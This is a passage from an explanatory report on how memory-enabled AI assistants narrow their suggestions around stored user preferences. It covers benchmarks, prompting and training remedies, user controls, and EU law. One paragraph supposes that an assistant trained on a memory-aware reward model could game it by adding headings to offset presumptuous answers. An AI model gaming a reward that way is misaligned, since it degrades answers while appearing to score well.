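| Self-Critic, ComoRAG | 6.7% | Little change |

No method greatly reduced over-personalisation without also weakening the model's memory of the user. Even with the gains, scores stayed well below those of models without memory. GPT-4o-mini scored 83 out of 100 on OP-Bench without memory and 56 with simple retrieval, its best result with any memory system. A 20% gain would raise the 56 to 67, leaving a gap of 16 points. Part of that gap is unavoidable. The total score also covers more than repetition, so it may rise because the model makes fewer stray remarks, even if its answers are no more varied.

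### Telling the model to be selective

Developers can change an instruction in minutes, so it is the easiest remedy to try. The mildest version tested is RPEval's reminder that some preferences may not apply. In the multiple-choice task, it raised the share of irrelevant preferences that models recognised by 2 to 16 percentage points, but it hardly helped when models wrote answers.

*BenchPreS* got much better results by adding two sentences to its prompt. The first tells the model to include only preferences that suit the task, and the second tells it to suppress any that would violate the task's norms or expectations.

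| Model | Unsuitable preferences used, before | After | Suitable preferences used, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 12.80% | 88.69% | 84.87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 14.04% | 87.93% | 84.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 21.52% | 87.33% | 86.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 40.68% | 87.63% | 84.84% |

Gemini 3 Pro went from the worst of the four models to the best. It could evidently identify unsuitable preferences, but it didn't act on this until the prompt included an instruction to do so. Much of the original difference between the models may therefore reflect their default behaviour rather than their ability to identify unsuitable preferences. DeepSeek V3.2 still used two in five unsuitable preferences, so the same two sentences would not be enough for every product.

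The wording may explain why this prompt worked better than RPEval's reminder, which also told the model to refer to the user's persona where appropriate. The difference in tasks may matter just as much. Jokes in a letter to a tax office break a norm that appears many times in any model's training data, but an instruction to respect norms might not change the answer about Leeds, because suggesting five climbing venues to a climber doesn't break one. Running each prompt on the other benchmark would help separate the two explanations.

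PRISK provides the most direct evidence on narrowing. Wang and colleagues had five models reason about whether they needed the user's profile and retrieved conversations before answering the question. In the table, higher scores are better, and the last column shows each model's coverage of useful options when it has no information about the user.

| Model | Avoiding irrelevant mentions, before → after | Useful options covered, before → after | Useful options covered without user information |
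|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5% → 100.0% | 39.1% → 45.4% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% → 91.0% | 30.6% → 38.9% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51.7% → 96.5% | 36.6% → 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1% → 85.5% | 46.9% → 53.1% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5% → 81.0% | 22.1% → 36.3% | 71.3% |

Reflection removed most of the irrelevant mentions in four of the five models but restored few of the missing options. GPT-5.4-mini had lost 47 points of coverage and regained 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro regained the most, but still less than a third of what it had lost.

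It seems easier for a model to stop mentioning a user's details than to undo their effect on its suggestions. Wang and colleagues think the details change the range of answers the model considers, not just how it words them. This fits the research on entrainment, because the profile is still in the model's input while it writes, whatever the model concluded beforehand.

A simpler explanation is that the model treats the profile as relevant. Many of PRISK's questions request advice, and a user's age could reasonably matter for a question about side income. The model would then narrow the list even while using the profile as intended. To separate the two explanations, researchers could delete the profile from the input whenever the model classifies it as unnecessary. If the options then came back, the profile text left in the input would be the cause. If the model seldom classified the profile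 as unnecessary, the problem would be how it decides whether the profile is relevant.

Reflection could make narrowing harder to notice. Before reflection, Claude Haiku 4.5 referred to the user throughout its answers, which showed her that it was drawing on her profile. After reflection it rarely did this, but its answers still covered only 39% of the useful options.

### Working out the role before answering

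Asking whether a preference is necessary invites a yes or a no. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* uses a similar choice in one of its prompts. The model marks each preference "apply" or "suppress", then writes an answer that leaves this reasoning out. Neither label fits a liking for spicy food well if the user would enjoy one or two spicy restaurants among several others. A model that marks it "apply" has no instruction to keep the rest of the list general.

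RP-Reasoner, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, keeps all three roles. It approximates their level 2 assistant, which infers what the user wants from how she phrased the question. It works in five steps:

1. It takes ignore, support and dominate as the candidate intents for a preference.
2. For each candidate, the model imagines how the user would ideally have phrased her question if that were her intent. It then ranks the candidates by how close this ideal question is to the real one.
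3. The model separately ranks the candidates by how likely this user is to want or accept each of them.
4. The two ranks are added for each candidate, and the lowest total wins. A tie is settled at random.
5. The model writes the answer, with the winning role as an instruction.

In symbols, the chosen intent is

i* = argmin [rank_fit(i) + rank_prior(i)]

Using ranks instead of probabilities has a drawback, as the earlier example of a user asking where to eat over the holidays shows. Under the invented probabilities, her question was most typical of someone who wants their preference ignored, then of someone who wants it to support the answer, then of someone who wants it to dominate. Before she asked, the most likely intent for spicy food was support, followed by ignore and then dominate. For a vegetarian diet, dominate was the most likely by a wide margin, and we can assume that the model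 ranks support second.

| Role | Fit with the question | Prior rank, spicy food | Total | Prior rank, vegetarian diet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Support | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Dominate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

For spicy food, "ignore" and "support" tie at 3, so RP-Reasoner picks one of them at random. This does little harm, because the full calculation gave "support" 53% and "ignore" 41%, and either answer would be acceptable to the user. For the vegetarian diet, all three roles tie at 4, so RP-Reasoner would ignore her diet one time in three, even though the full calculation gave "dominate" 92%. Using ranks loses this information, because first place counts the same whether its probability is 98% or 40%.

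The method rarely seems to fail this way in practice. With RP-Reasoner, GPT-4.1 chose the right role for 90% of binding preferences, and all its written answers respected them. The model's ranking of fit probably reflects the fact that a vegetarian needn't mention her diet every time. The formula also treats the prior as independent of the question, but the prompt for the prior includes the question, so the two rankings overlap more than the theory suggests.

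Feng and colleagues also tested each ranking alone. Ranking by fit made the models less likely to use preferences, and ranking by prior made them more likely to, so each partly corrects the other.

The next table shows how often written answers matched the correct role when there was one preference, first with the plain prompt and then with RP-Reasoner.

| Model | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
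| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% → 78% | 94% → 78% | 60% → 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2% → 72% | 100% → 94% | 96% → 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% → 70% | 100% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 7% → 72% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

These are large gains on the cases that models handle worst, and the three larger models lost almost nothing on other cases. Feng and colleagues also report that filter-bubble errors were much less severe. But the last step describes support as loosely as the judge's instructions do, so an answer could follow that step, pass the test and still be narrow.

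The results are much weaker when the assistant has several preferences to consider, as assistants with memory normally do. When every preference was irrelevant, GPT-4.1 handled all of them correctly in 63% of its answers, up from 0%. When only some were irrelevant, the figure stayed at 1%. GPT-5 reached 55% in the first case and 4% in the second. The method seems to help models recognise when no stored preference applies, but not pick out the one or two that do.

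RP-Reasoner uses about twice as much computation as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In the multiple-choice task with several preferences, GPT-5 got every role right on 30% of questions with RP-Reasoner, compared with 12% when it reasoned three times and took a majority vote.

Feng and colleagues also tested the method on cases that a large commercial assistant had got wrong. The table shows the share of answers that handled every preference correctly and, for the commercial cases, the severity of the errors on a scale from 0 to 5.

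| Method | RPEval | Commercial failures | Severity, commercial failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.3% | 48.2% | 1.90 |
| Reminder | 1.3% | 12.6% | 3.27 |
| Step by step | 6.7% | 34.2% | 2.22 |
| RP-Reasoner | 24.0% | 73.4% | 1.07 |

The RP-Reasoner paper reports that the method resolves about 80% of the commercial assistant's failures, roughly midway between the 73.4% here and the 83.4% it scored when each preference counted separately. But the plain prompt already resolved 48% of these cases, so the rise from 48% to 73% is a fairer measure of what RP-Reasoner adds, and it is still substantial.

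The reminder made results on the commercial cases much worse, for unclear reasons. It had no effect on the RPEval questions in the same comparison, and the reminder that Hu and colleagues tested was among the more effective methods on OP-Bench. Feng and colleagues describe the commercial results as highly consistent with RPEval, but the plain prompt scored 1.3% on one and 48.2% on the other. An instruction's effect on a benchmark may not carry over to a product, even when the instruction sounds harmless, so developers should first test it on the product's own failures.

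### Training on people's judgements

Instructions have to counteract any habits a model learned in training, so changing the training might be more effective. In *BenchPreS*, when models left out unsuitable preferences, they usually reasoned by listing the preferences on record, judging each one against the recipient and task, and explicitly excluding those that conflicted. Developers could train models on such reasoning, though *BenchPreS* doesn't test this.

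Another approach is to change what training rewards. Existing reward models favour answers written with memory far more often than users do. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore built a reward model from users' own choices between answers written with and without their memories, using only the 291 comparisons in which the user clearly preferred one answer.

First, a language model read batches of ten comparisons, along with the users' choices, and proposed features that might explain them. After merging duplicates, the researchers had about a dozen features. In one run there were twelve, of which nine described the answer in general, such as its length and headings. The other three concerned memory: whether the memories were relevant to the question, whether they justified the answer's assumptions about the user, and whether the answer assumed more about her than the question established.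 The researchers then fitted a weight to each feature:

p = σ(b + w · x)

Here x holds the differences between the two answers on each feature, w holds the weights, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into p, the probability that the user prefers the answer written with memory.

The researchers tested the model on users whose choices it had not seen in training.

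| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choose the answer without memory | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 58.1% |
| Model judge with a list of criteria | 59.6% |
| Reward model, memory features only | 62.5% |
| Reward model, general features only | 67.0% |
| Reward model, all features | 72.8% |

The full model does well, given that users who repeated the exercise three days later confirmed only 73.9% of their own strong preferences. The model was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident. Giving a model judge a list of criteria hardly helped, so most of the gain seems to come from learning how much weight people put on each criterion.

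Comparing the reward model with a 55% baseline somewhat overstates its advantage. Users tended to prefer Claude's answers with memory and Gemini's without, and were almost evenly divided on GPT's. The published accuracies fit a split of 110 comparisons for GPT-5.2, 136 for Gemini and 45 for Claude. If that split is right, a rule that always picked the more popular version for each assistant would have been correct about 64% of the time. The reward model beats that rule by about 9 points rather than 18.

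Nobody has yet used this reward model to train an assistant. An assistant trained on its scores could learn to make up for presumptuous answers by adding headings, because extra headings have a weight of +0.646 and unwarranted personal assumptions have a weight of only −0.201. Suppose the answer with memory is one standard deviation higher on both features, the other features are equal and the constant is zero. The total is then 0.445, so the model gives that answer a 61% chance of being preferred.

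A model trained with a reward based on people's choices probably wouldn't learn to offer more options either. People gave broader coverage almost no weight in their choices, perhaps because they can't easily see what an answer leaves out. Rewarding coverage directly would instead favour overlong lists.

Developers could use the reward model without any further training. The assistant would write both answers and show the one with the higher score. This would double the computation for each reply, but developers could limit it to questions where the system has retrieved a memory that may not be relevant.

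### Protecting the range of options

The remedies so far are meant to improve the list indirectly, through better decisions about the preference. A developer could also target the list directly. Spadea and Seneviratne tested one way to do this with recipes. When a user's ratings tie two features too closely together, such as Italian food and tomato, their system edits some of those ratings before passing the user's record to the model.

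They tried three kinds of edit. The mildest lowers the ratings but mostly keeps their spread, so a margherita pizza drops from 5 to 2 and tomato pasta from 4 to 1. A harsher one sets both ratings to 0, and the third deletes the dishes from the record. They edited either the same share of ratings for everyone or a share learned separately for each user.

| Method | Fits the request, breaks the habit | Fits the request, repeats the habit | Doesn't fit the request |
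|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25.2% | 25.8% | 49.0% |
| Written instruction to avoid the habit | 19.3% | 18.6% | 62.1% |
| Mild edit, share learned per user | 32.4% | 21.6% | 46.0% |
| Deletion, same share for everyone | 32.8% | 22.0% | 45.2% |

Spadea and Seneviratne rate the mild, individually tuned edit best overall. In their results, though, deleting the same share for everyone did at least as well on two of the three measures. Deletion is also simpler and doesn't tell the model that the user dislikes a pizza she loves. The written instruction did worse than no change, mainly because fewer suggestions fitted the request.

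This is early evidence. The test covered 20 users with ten requests each, so chance could produce a gain of about 7 points. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters and failed to meet nearly half of the requests even without any changes. A larger model would probably follow the written instruction better. Still, this is one of the few tests that looked at what the assistant recommended instead of whether it mentioned the user.

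Three other designs seem promising, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether they reduce narrowing.

**Draft without memory, then adapt.** The assistant first answers the question as if it knew nothing about the user. In a second pass it receives her preferences, removes anything she can't use and adds a few suggestions that suit her. Let N be the options in the draft, X those that a binding preference rules out, and S the additions. The final list is

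R = (N \ X) ∪ S

The general options stay in the answer because the second pass can remove an option only for a binding reason. For Leeds, the draft might contain a museum, the market, a park and a walk along the canal, and the second pass would add one climbing gym. The draft may be largely free of her preference, since the models that Lu and colleagues tested seldom favoured a preference when they weren't given the memories.

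The second pass would need limits, or the model might rewrite the whole list around climbing. Any web search for the draft would also have to leave out her tastes. The assistant must still recognise which preferences are binding. In RPEval's multiple-choice task, GPT-4.1 recognised nearly all of the binding preferences but only about a third of the supporting ones, possibly because it mistook many of those for binding ones. If it mistook her taste for climbing for a binding preference, it would delete the museum from the list.

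**Reserving places for general options.** The assistant could reserve some suggestions, for example three of every five, for options unrelated to the preference. This protects the user when the assistant misjudges the preference's role. For the user who likes spicy food, the invented probabilities were 6% for wanting only spicy places, 53% for wanting some and 41% for not caring. A list of five Sichuan restaurants fully suits the user only in the first case. Two spicy places and three others suit the user in the second case and still offer some choice in the other two.

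The reserved options must lie outside the preference, or suggestions that combine it with something else will fill the reserved places. All five dishes in the protein-heavy list for the child who likes vegetables would count as vegetable dishes, so reserving three places for vegetable dishes wouldn't have changed the list. Reserving them for dishes without added protein would have brought in ratatouille or roast squash. Binding preferences need an exemption, since nobody wants three of their restaurant suggestions to serve only food they can't eat. The rule also can't help someone who asks for a single recommendation.

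**Ask a clarifying question.** The assistant could ask the woman in Leeds whether she wants to climb on Saturday or do something else with her parents. Questions take time, so they are worth asking only when a wrong guess would cost more. If p is the probability of the most likely role, L the cost of getting the role wrong and c the cost of the question, the assistant should ask when

(1 − p) · L > c

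Suppose support is the most likely role, at 53%, and answering a clarifying question takes the user one unit of effort. If a poor list of restaurants sets her back by only 1.5 units, because she can ask again, the expected loss from not asking is about 0.7 units and the assistant should answer straight away. If a missing option in careers advice sets her back by 50 units, the expected loss is 23.5 and the assistant should ask first. When the stakes are high, an assistant using RP-Reasoner could ask the user to settle a tie instead of choosing at random.

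*BenchPreS* describes checking with the user as a partial remedy, because assistants increasingly send messages and complete tasks when nobody is there to reply. In a chat, the assistant can often avoid the delay of asking by giving a broad answer first, then offering to narrow it to a stated preference such as climbing.

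## What users can see and control

Memory controls can let a user see that an assistant used a preference, change or delete the preference, and get an answer without it. Only an answer without the preference can show her what it excluded. If the assistant suggests a climbing gym she doesn't want, she can ask it to remove the gym, but she can't ask for a museum she doesn't know it left out. Seeing that the assistant used a preference can make her suspicious of a list, and changing or deleting the preference can improve later lists.

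### What each assistant offers

The table is based on the companies' help pages. The OpenAI pages date from late October 2026 and the Anthropic pages from late November. Google's main page on these controls dates from March, so some details for Gemini may have changed.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what is stored | Memory summary, which may omit details | List of topics | Memory summary, added in November 2026 |
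| See what shaped an answer | "Sources" below the answer | Citations for old chats that Claude searched | Labels for saved information and past chats |
| Change or delete it | Correct the summary; delete memories and their sources | Edit or delete a topic | Delete chats and disconnect apps |
| Get an answer without it | Temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Chat with memory off | Chat with Personal Intelligence off, or "Try without personalization" |
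| Keep memory to one project | Project-only memory | Project with "Use account memory" off | None listed |

ChatGPT gives the most detail about what shaped an answer. Its "Sources" list can include a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or an email, and the user can mark a source as not relevant. But OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Gemini's labels can be wrong, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. If the woman in Leeds saw a link to her old chat about climbing shoes, she would have a reason to ask for something else, but she still wouldn't know what the answer had left out. None of the three companies describes a notice that would tell her.

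Deleting a preference often takes more than one step. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from, so the user has to delete both. Anthropic says that deleting a conversation doesn't remove the memories Claude made from it. Google tells users to remove a connected app's information by deleting every chat that contains it and disconnecting the app. A father who wanted Gemini to forget the golf course would therefore lose everything else it draws from his photos. He could instead tell Gemini that he doesn't like golf, as Google suggests. Grush complained in August 2026 that an activity log had largely replaced Gemini's clean list of memories, a few months before Google added the summary.

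ChatGPT also has an option called "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting its source. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the information can still affect which suggestions the model makes. In PRISK, models that had mostly stopped mentioning the user still left out many useful options. A user who selects "Don't mention this again" might therefore get an equally narrow list and find it harder to tell why.

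Editing a note is often better than deleting it. The note about bouldering is true, and the woman will want the assistant to use it when she next buys climbing shoes. She could change it to "Likes bouldering; use this only when I ask about climbing". ChatGPT and Claude both let users make such corrections in their own words, but there seems to be no published test of whether the models then follow them.

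Temporary and incognito chats can still be personalised. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat can use memories and custom instructions unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. Claude's incognito chats don't use memory, but Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that Claude can still access the personal preferences and styles in the user's profile. Someone who has written "I'm a keen climber" there would need to remove it to get an answer that doesn't take it into account.

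In ChatGPT and Claude, a user who becomes suspicious of an answer has to start a new chat and ask again, because she can't turn memory off during a chat. Gemini's "Try without personalization" regenerates the answer in the same chat. This is the most useful of these controls against narrowing, because the user can reach it as soon as she doubts an answer. A Gemini user can also turn off Personal Intelligence partway through a chat, but Gemini can still use what she said earlier in that chat.

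Users can keep their preferences on one subject from affecting answers about another by using separate projects. For example, a cyclist could plan a colleague's retirement present in its own project to keep his own hobby out of the suggestions. In Claude, this works only if he turns off "Use account memory", because projects otherwise draw on his general memory.

### What people know about memory

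Controls don't help people who don't know about them. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues (not the team that built PRISK) surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in April and May 2025. In a field study, they also had 800 people put 13 standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and send back the answers. They found that 68% of active ChatGPT users did not know that the memory bank, the list of saved memories, existed. Even among users with saved memories, 55% didn't know about it.

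After looking through their lists, 23% of participants wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might, but 91% said they would keep using memory. By the end of the study, after seeing how their assistants personalised answers, only 26% said they would. The drop may partly reflect a change of question, since the paper describes the earlier answer as being about memory and the later one as being about personalisation in general.

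ChatGPT's answers were unreliable when users asked what it knew about them. It told 39% of users who had put their name in their custom instructions that it didn't know their name. It gave a name to 24% of those who hadn't, and the name was wrong in 15 of 36 cases. A name is much easier to check than the influence of a preference, so a user who asks "Did my climbing affect this list?" shouldn't put much weight on the reply.

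The 1,200 survey participants also wrote instructions for when a chatbot should personalise its answers. About 22% wanted no personalisation for work, and 9% wanted it only for work. Many instructions, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required", were too vague to follow. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues conclude that users can't yet control personalisation reliably through transparency, memory lists or instructions, and they argue for structural changes.

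The evidence is strongest on whether users are aware of memory. The ChatGPT users in the field study used GPT-4o mini, and the study predates the June 2026 memory system and the current controls, so a repeat might find that more people know about memory. But a company that relies on users to correct narrow answers would need to show that users actually correct them.

The field study also gives a reason for caution about tests with simulated users. When the researchers added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time. Of 400 real ChatGPT users, half of them Black, only one got that suggestion. Answers to real users could also be too uniform. Of 387 ChatGPT users who got an answer about cuisines, 378 were offered both Italian and Mexican, and only four were offered Ethiopian.

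The paper reports more personalisation than users wanted for most topics, but its measure can't establish this. The measure is the share of a user's five suggestions that fall outside the five most common ones overall. If a model picked five films at random from a list of 20 for each user, each film would reach a quarter of users, and 75% of suggestions would fall outside the top five even though no answer was personalised. Some of the apparent personalisation may therefore be ordinary variation between answers.

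### Why the choice might still belong to users

The best argument for leaving the choice to users is the survey's finding that they want different things. For a question about dinner that night, 66% of respondents wanted a personalised answer, compared with 21% for a request to write a short piece of Python code. Any fixed rule for the dinner question would disappoint at least a third of people. *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the paper by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, also says that users vary widely in what they want.

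Switching memory off also disadvantages some people more than others. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black participants rated their worry about generic answers at 6.2 and their worry about stereotyped answers at 6.4. White participants rated these worries at 4.8 and 3.6. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues call this a double bind, because avoiding one problem exposes people to the other. A company can't resolve it with a single setting for everyone.

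The user often knows something that the assistant doesn't, such as whether her parents can climb. That is a good reason to let her overrule the assistant, but it doesn't justify relying on her to notice its errors. It seems sensible for the company to make broad answers the default for broad questions and to give the user a control beside each answer. The fall from 91% to 26% suggests that people form firmer views about personalisation when they see it working than when they read about it in settings.

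### A procedure for important questions

Users can check for themselves whether an assistant is narrowing its answers. Suppose a vegetarian wants to know what to serve at a family party.

1. **Ask the broad question in a chat without memory.** In ChatGPT this means an unpersonalised temporary chat.
2. **Withhold the favoured answer.** She shouldn't mention that she is leaning towards a vegetable curry.
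3. **Compare the result with the usual answer.** She asks the same question with memory on, for the same number of suggestions.
4. **Add the preference with its scope.** She might write, "I'm vegetarian, but that's for my own meals only. Keep the list and make sure there's something I can eat."

Researchers have tested the idea behind the first step most thoroughly. PRISK and MemBubble both found that models offered a wider range of options when they had no information about the user. However, the researchers removed that information in their own test set-ups and didn't use the switches in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

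There is only indirect evidence that it helps when users withhold the answer they favour. People who used Sharma and colleagues' neutral chat system tended to ask questions that favoured their own views, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to hide those views, so the experiment doesn't show how much hiding them would help.

Comparing an answer given with memory to one given without it can reveal an omission, but nobody seems to have tested whether users notice. Breadth hardly affected which answers people preferred, even when they saw both, so users have to look for missing options deliberately. Repeating the question once or twice also helps, because answers vary from run to run. If roast chicken appears in every answer without memory and in none with it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

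The advice about scope is untested, and some results are discouraging. In Lu and colleagues' test, models often used a preference even when the situation made clear that it didn't apply. That is why the preference should come last, after the assistant has given the broad list. Developers' selective prompts worked well for formal letters, so a user's own sentence about scope might help too.

No study has tested the four steps together, and they take too much effort for most decisions about what to have for dinner. They are better suited to choosing a career, making a large purchase or searching the literature. The doctoral student who prefers interview studies would have a good chance of finding the STAR experiment in the answer given without memory. But the steps can't reveal an option that never appears in the model's answers to any user, so a librarian or colleague is also worth asking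 about such questions.

### Whether the law requires an answer without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that is not based on profiling. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, and gives personal preferences as an example. A summary of a user's tastes compiled from past chats seems to fit this definition.

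On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission gave it until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). As of early December 2026, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act is therefore in force but doesn't yet bind ChatGPT. The August decision did not cover Gemini or Claude.

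It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rule will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the obligations will apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is not yet settled whether they will extend to ordinary chat, which can answer without searching the web. Il Sole 24 Ore adds that it needs to be clarified when a chatbot contains a recommender system. A ranked list of web results seems to come from one, but five ideas for a Saturday that the model wrote without searching may not.

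Tech Policy Press argues that if the rule does apply, OpenAI may already meet it because users can switch memory off and use a temporary chat. The model would still use whatever they reveal in that chat.

The EDPB (2025), the board of European data-protection authorities, sets a stricter standard in its guidelines. Platforms should present the options equally, without nudging users towards the one based on profiling, and should stop collecting data for profiling while the other option is active. A setting that users must find again for every new chat looks weak by that standard. Gemini's switch would also fall short because, according to Google, a chat with Personal Intelligence off can still be saved and used to personalise another chat. But the guidelines interpret the law for online platforms, and it has not been established that they apply to a chat assistant's memory.

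Data-protection law gives users in the EU and the UK some power. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Memory relies on the user's consent there, which they can withdraw at any time. This right lets users stop the processing, but it doesn't entitle them to get a second answer for comparison or to be told what the first one left out.

In the United States, the closest rules concern discrimination. In the 2025 field study, Gemini's suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods differed significantly between men and women. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues note that US law restricts discriminatory advertising of housing and credit, but that it is unclear how this applies to chatbots. Even if the law did apply, it would forbid certain differences between groups but would not give anyone a right to an answer that doesn't use memory.
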